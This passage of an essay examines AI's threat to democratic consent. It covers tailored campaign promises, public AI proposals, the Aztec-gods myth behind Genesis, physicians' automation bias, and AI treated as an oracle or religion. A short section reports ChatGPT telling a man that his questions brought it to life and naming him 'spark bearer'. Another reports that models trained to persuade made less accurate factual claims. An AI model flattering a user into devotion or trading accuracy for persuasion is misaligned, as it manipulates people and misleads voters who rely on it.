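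Foreign governments have even less control. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026. Days earlier, an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. A prime minister who depends on an American system for advice could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington, and voters at home could do nothing about it.

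### A different promise for every voter

AI can also weaken consent when the ruler is human. Schmidt told NPR that political leaders could use it to "promise everything to everyone," with messages for each individual. A candidate could promise dairy farmers higher milk prices and city families cheaper milk. Politicians have always done a bit of this, but reporters could compare speeches in different towns, while nobody outside the campaign can compare millions of private conversations. Voters would then have consented to policies that can't all happen, and would struggle to prove which promises the winner had broken.

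In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI can change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers compared participants' views before and after. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, adding under one percentage point to the change in people's views. The most effective methods led models to use many factual claims, and where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the claims less accurate.

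That is evidence against the popular fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each voter, but it doesn't do much to answer Schmidt's fear. The models in the experiments gave different people different arguments for the same position, while Schmidt's politician takes a different position with each voter. This is easier, because people don't need to be persuaded to accept a promise of what they already want.

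Campaigns have adopted AI quickly. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026), citing Poynter, reports that this spending in the November 2026 US midterms was over 3,000 times the 2024 level, and attributes about 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000. These figures don't show that the ads changed any votes. Most ads are also public, so opponents can find and answer them, unlike Schmidt's private promises.

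### Spreading the power

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders acknowledge many of these dangers but are still fairly hopeful. Sanders told Scott Douglas Jacobsen, in *Rewiring Democracy*, that AI increases the power of whoever controls it. In Massachusetts, his colleagues are testing AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals. He contrasted this with the United Arab Emirates' plan to draft laws with AI, and said he can't do the same with the next ChatGPT, however good it is.

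Schneier and Sanders therefore want to spread the power more widely. One of their proposals is public AI, which a government agency would build and run under public oversight. Private models would still exist but would have to match its standards, much as private insurers would have to compete with a public option in health care. Singapore and Switzerland have already published open models.

Schneier gave other examples on the Ash Center's *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy*. In Japan, the software engineer Takahiro Anno used AI to answer voters' questions when he ran for office in Tokyo in 2024, and came fifth out of more than 50 candidates. He has since won a seat in the upper house, and his party uses AI to interview citizens and turn their views into policy proposals. In California, the news organization CalMatters uses AI to search politicians' speeches, votes and donations, then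 passes anything odd to journalists. A similar tool could catch a candidate who promises different things to different voters, if campaigns had to publish what their chatbots say.

These examples show that AI can help citizens as well as rulers. They are small, though, and the hardest part of the proposal is political. As Schneier told Jacobsen, powerful people change the law to protect their power, so the people who could share it most easily have the least reason to do so. Public AI would also move control from companies to the government, which is an improvement only if current leaders can't quietly rewrite the model's rules.

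Sanders expects that his AI assistant may soon question every candidate's AI and then tell him how to vote. He mostly welcomes this but warns of a "slippery slope to outsourcing democracy itself to the machines." A voter is free to choose such an assistant, replace it whenever she likes, and decide whether to ask for its reasons.

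## Why people might obey AI as an oracle or a god

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt worry that whole societies will stop asking AI for its reasons because they are in awe of it. They open the chapter "Politics" with a story about awe.

### Montezuma and the Spaniards

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred men. In the story from *Genesis* that Michigan Public retells, the Aztecs seem to have believed the newcomers were gods. Their emperor, Montezuma, received the Spaniards, followed their advice and became their hostage. Cortés ruled through him for a time before the Spaniards took over openly.

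In this comparison, AI is like the Spaniards. The hosts mistake a powerful stranger's power for something divine, and by the time they learn better, they have handed over the government. Kissinger raised a similar idea in his 2018 Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, where he asked whether human history might "go the way of the Incas," who found Spanish culture incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring. He wrote that essay alone, so the Aztec story may well have been his contribution to the book.

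Many historians no longer believe that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) argues that there is little evidence they ever seriously did. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god, though he had every reason to boast about it. One of the first people to print the claim, in 1552, was his former chaplain, who had never crossed the Atlantic. The best-known version, in which the Aztecs took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east as promised, did not appear in full until the 1560s, in a history that a Spanish friar compiled with Indigenous students. Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent, was also the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital.

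The students had their own reasons to repeat the tale. They came from families of priests and nobles who had failed to foresee the invasion, and a prophecy made that failure look like fate. Translation was also a problem. The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god," but the word could also mean a demon or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. Cortés once sent a scarred, lame, one-eyed old musketeer into the forest to play a *teotl*, an odd choice if the word meant a god in the Christian sense.

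Montezuma's time as a proxy ruler is doubtful too. Cortés claimed he arrested the emperor about a week after arriving in the capital and ruled through him for more than five months. But he had about 500 men in a city of a quarter of a million and depended on his hosts for food. Townsend thinks the arrest more likely happened in April 1520, when a rival Spanish force landed with orders to seize Cortés and he had nothing left to lose. Cortés had a legal motive for claiming an earlier date, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. The historian Matthew Restall, interviewed in Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), said many of the supposed facts about the meeting "were invented or propagated 500 years ago."

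If the Aztecs did not take the Spaniards for gods, the comparison has a different lesson. Their defeat suggests that people can judge a stronger power correctly and still be unable to stop it. According to Townsend, the Aztecs understood quite well what they were facing. Montezuma had painters record the strangers' numbers, horses and ships, and messengers reported on every stage of their march. Aztec warriors learned to zigzag their canoes so that Spanish gunners couldn't aim at them.

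Newer histories give Spanish technology less credit than Townsend does. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews several that put Indigenous alliances at the center of the conquest. Peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful against the Aztecs. These alliances may be the better comparison for AI, since a party or government can use a machine to beat its rivals without worshipping it. Montezuma is a poor model for a leader who defers to good advice, because the Spaniards already had him in irons by the time he was certainly their proxy.

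### From good answers to obedience

The fear in *Genesis* is plausible even without the Aztec example. A finance ministry might buy an AI forecaster that beats its staff's forecasts for two years, although nobody can follow how it works. The staff would check it less and less, because their checks would nearly always confirm its forecasts. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ten years later, the people who could build a forecast by hand would have retired, and their successors would never have had to build one. If the machine then recommended something strange, nobody there could tell whether it was wrong, so the ministry would follow the recommendation.

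Kissinger developed most of this argument before he wrote *Genesis*, starting with an essay in The Atlantic. In it he described AlphaZero, a chess program that was given only the rules and taught itself in a few hours to play better than any master, in a style nobody had seen before. He worried that such systems would reach their goals without being able to explain how. He imagined a driverless car that had to choose whom to hit and thought that, if asked about its choice, it might truthfully answer, "You would not understand." At this stage, he worried less about people obeying AI than about them losing the capacity to think for themselves by "merely accepting the results."

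Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher first discussed obedience to AI in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. They expected the "seeming perfection" of its answers to make people overconfident, and thought automation bias would be especially strong when a machine wrote in an authoritative tone. They also thought people's critical thinking and writing might atrophy, and asked when doctors would "no longer feel comfortable questioning the answers their software gives them." They wrote that an apparently all-knowing instrument that nobody could understand "may trigger a resurgence in mystic religiosity."

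When Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on his thoughts about technology, it gave them one real title, with the wrong date, and made up the rest. Kissinger could easily spot the fakes because he knew what he had written. He and his co-authors feared that people would lose this kind of independent knowledge.

In *Genesis*, Kissinger and colleagues worry about a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", which is the broadest form of the same fear. Ferguson's foreword links this worry to the 2018 essay, although the phrase isn't there. Mundie signed neither of the earlier essays. His name on the book shows that he accepted the argument, but it was already well developed by then.

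The 2023 essay had a mixed reception. Berkowitz's *The New Human-Machine World* (2023) agreed that knowledge was becoming "something humanly unknowable" again, with an inhuman intelligence in the place of God. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger, the Man Who Nearly Started WWIII, Is Making Bonkers Predictions* compared the essay to an acid trip and pointed out that ChatGPT couldn't do elementary arithmetic. The point about arithmetic is now outdated, but parts of the essay did deserve mockery. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher suggested that, if observation creates reality in quantum theory, very fast machine observers might speed up changes in reality. Physicists have long used machines to make measurements without any such effect.

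*Genesis* also relies on a weak historical precedent. It compares obedience to an unexplained machine with whole populations' obedience to the ideologies of the 20th century. But those ideologies offered explanations for everything, and people living under Stalin had reasons to obey that had nothing to do with mystery.

A more serious objection is that modern people often accept things that no one has explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Newton could calculate the effects of gravity, but he would not guess its cause. Nobody considers aspirin or Newton premodern, because anyone could test whether the pill worked and whether the planets were where he predicted. Unexplained authority becomes dangerous when people can't test it or aren't allowed to.

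Opacity is a matter of degree. People can check an AI's proofs and forecasts even if they don't understand the model that produced them, but they have no similar way to check its advice on whether to start a war. The argument in *Genesis* is strongest for decisions of that kind, which are often the ones that reach a head of government.

### A tool, an oracle and a god

Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia tested several oracles to decide which to trust, by having messengers ask them what he was doing on a particular day. Delphi answered correctly that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. Croesus then asked Delphi whether he should attack Persia, and the priestess replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained, the priestess told him he should have asked which empire she meant, and Croesus agreed that the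 fault was his.

Croesus first tested the oracle as one would test a tool. People trust a tool for the jobs it has done well and stop trusting it when it fails. He then consulted it as an oracle, acting on an answer he could not check, although he still chose the question and had his own reasons for wanting the war. A leader can do a great deal of damage this way without ever worshipping the oracle. By the end Croesus was close to worship, because he blamed himself for the oracle's failure.

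*Genesis* takes the third stage seriously. Michigan Public reports that two possible reactions to AI particularly concern Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt: people may "develop it into a religion," or "they'll fight a war against it." In his foreword, Ferguson lists six unattractive outcomes of the race to build AI, and in one of them AI has its deepest and most lasting influence in religious structures, not in states. He doesn't explain whether people would worship AI or whether existing religions would use it as a tool, as a priest might to draft sermons, which would be a very different future.

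According to Losey's account of Schmidt's talk at the Nixon Library, Kissinger asked to try Anthropic's latest models, and the company's head, Dario Amodei, told him to come up with a question. Kissinger asked for a new religion designed to spread rapidly today. The detailed answer astonished him, and Schmidt said it was the moment when he fully understood the power of AI. Losey gave the same request to OpenAI's o3 Pro in 2025. After thirteen minutes it produced an eleven-point plan for a faith called the Synterra Path, which impressed him too.

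But neither man converted. AI was already good at writing, which is all that a plan for a religion requires. Getting people to devote their time to a religion is harder. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church devoted to an AI god in the 2010s and closed it a few years later. An AI could also design a religion whose god isn't an AI. Kissinger's experiment is more relevant to persuasion than to whether people will worship machines.

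Schmidt again discussed AI as a religion in a conversation with Graham Allison at Harvard on December 1, 2025. According to The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025), he recalled Kissinger telling him 20 years earlier that when people don't understand something, they either make it a new religion or take up arms. Kissinger became interested in AI only about ten years before the event, so Schmidt may have been summarizing many conversations. Schmidt said he had told Kissinger that he hoped for the religion, "because of course I benefit from the new religion, I guess."

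The headline omits "I guess", which makes a wry aside read like a confession. At the same event, Schmidt told the students that no duty was higher than preserving human agency and freedom. But the joke makes a fair point. Townsend observed that the conquistadors and their heirs preferred to dwell on the Indians' supposed adoration of them. Companies that sell AI also gain when customers are in awe of it, so their stories of astonished visitors, including the one about Kissinger, deserve some skepticism.

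Most people have chosen neither religion nor arms. They use AI to write emails and complain when it gets things wrong.

### How people treat advice from AI

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher worried about doctors in particular, so medicine is a good place to test their prediction. The results are mixed.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who could consult it often didn't use the better answers it could have given them.

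Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for the opposite mistake, following AI advice when it is wrong, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave chatbot advice to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, and planted errors in some of the advice for half of them. That half scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians who received sound advice. Despite their training, many made mistakes because they followed the chatbot.

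There is also some evidence for the loss of skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The drop may have another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload, but it is what the 2023 essay would lead one to expect.

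Doctors ignored good advice in one experiment and followed bad advice in another because they had trouble telling the two apart. They didn't need to be in awe of the machine to make either mistake. The experiments therefore support the worry about automation bias in *Genesis*, but not its further claim that people will come to treat AI with mystic religiosity.

None of these experiments tested political leaders, so the results may not apply to them. A president has rivals who want to prove the AI wrong, which should encourage checking. But presidents rarely get feedback as clear as that of doctors, who often learn within weeks whether a diagnosis was right. Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, described getting second opinions from chatbots, which is closer to using a tool than to consulting an oracle.

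Evidence of religious devotion is easier to find, though it is hard to judge how common it is. Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), the announcement of a Harvard event, mentions apps that simulate conversations with Jesus, new religions based on AI, and OpenAI's report of more than 70 million requests about religion each week. Those requests equal about 0.4% of the roughly 18 billion messages that ChatGPT's users were already sending each week in mid-2025, and many must come from students writing essays and believers who want a verse explained.

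Some cases go much further. In May 2025 Miles Klee reported in *Rolling Stone* on people whose partners had come to see ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. One partner, an Idaho mechanic, first used it to solve problems at work and translate Spanish, according to his wife. It later told him that his questions had brought it to life, and gave him the title "spark bearer." He went from using a tool to something like worshipping it, without pressure from any government or church. But he was one man at home with a wife who objected, whereas *Genesis* warns of societies in which nobody is left to object.

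### Trusting the machine before it deserves it

Santiago Ramos, an editor at the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds, thinks AI threatens democracy long before it becomes superintelligent. He wrote in early 2024, after Google's Gemini had produced historically absurd pictures, such as a Viking with African features. He describes democracy as a bet that people can be trusted to deliberate and choose between goods. If the public comes to see even a moderately powerful AI as an authority on technical and moral questions, he expects someone to argue that the people should no longer rule. Future leaders might then consult a machine as ancient kings consulted an oracle.

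Ramos is right that the danger depends on what people believe about AI. An AI with a mediocre record that people trust could do more harm to democracy than a brilliant one that nobody trusts. But his example of Gemini counts against the idea that people treat AI as an oracle, because users spotted its mistakes at once and posted them all over social media.

Ancient democracies consulted oracles too. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, the Athenians asked the oracle at Delphi what to do, and it answered that a "wooden wall" would save them. Some citizens thought this meant the fence around the Acropolis. Themistocles persuaded the assembly that it meant the fleet, and the Athenians won at Salamis. The oracle's answer was so vague that the citizens had to argue about it and decide for themselves. An AI can give a clear answer and explain what it meant. That makes it more useful than Delphi,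 but it also makes it easier for an assembly to follow the answer without debating it.

### Learning to object

In *The Wall Street Journal*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher put their hope in teaching people to "challenge rather than obey" AI, to question it methodically, and to decide which questions to keep for human thought. They trusted strong cultural norms more than laws to limit society's reliance on machines. *Genesis* ends in the same spirit. In the passage Losey quotes, it says that "Neither blind faith nor unjustified fear" can be the basis of an effective strategy, and that people need self-doubt to gain knowledge but self-confidence to act.

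This advice is hard to disagree with, but *Genesis* doesn't entirely follow it. Its chapter on security expresses the hope that people will accept a machine's impartiality "as necessarily superior to the self-interestedness of a human." Someone who takes that as settled has stopped questioning the machine's impartiality, which is what matters most to both sides in a conflict.

If people lose the skill to object because they rarely use it, telling them to object won't bring it back. They need practice on cases where the machine is wrong, but a good machine is rarely wrong. Airports have the same problem, because real weapons in hand luggage are rare and screeners stop expecting them. To keep screeners alert, airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans and record who notices. A cabinet office could occasionally plant a bad recommendation in its AI briefings and see whether any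 minister catches it.
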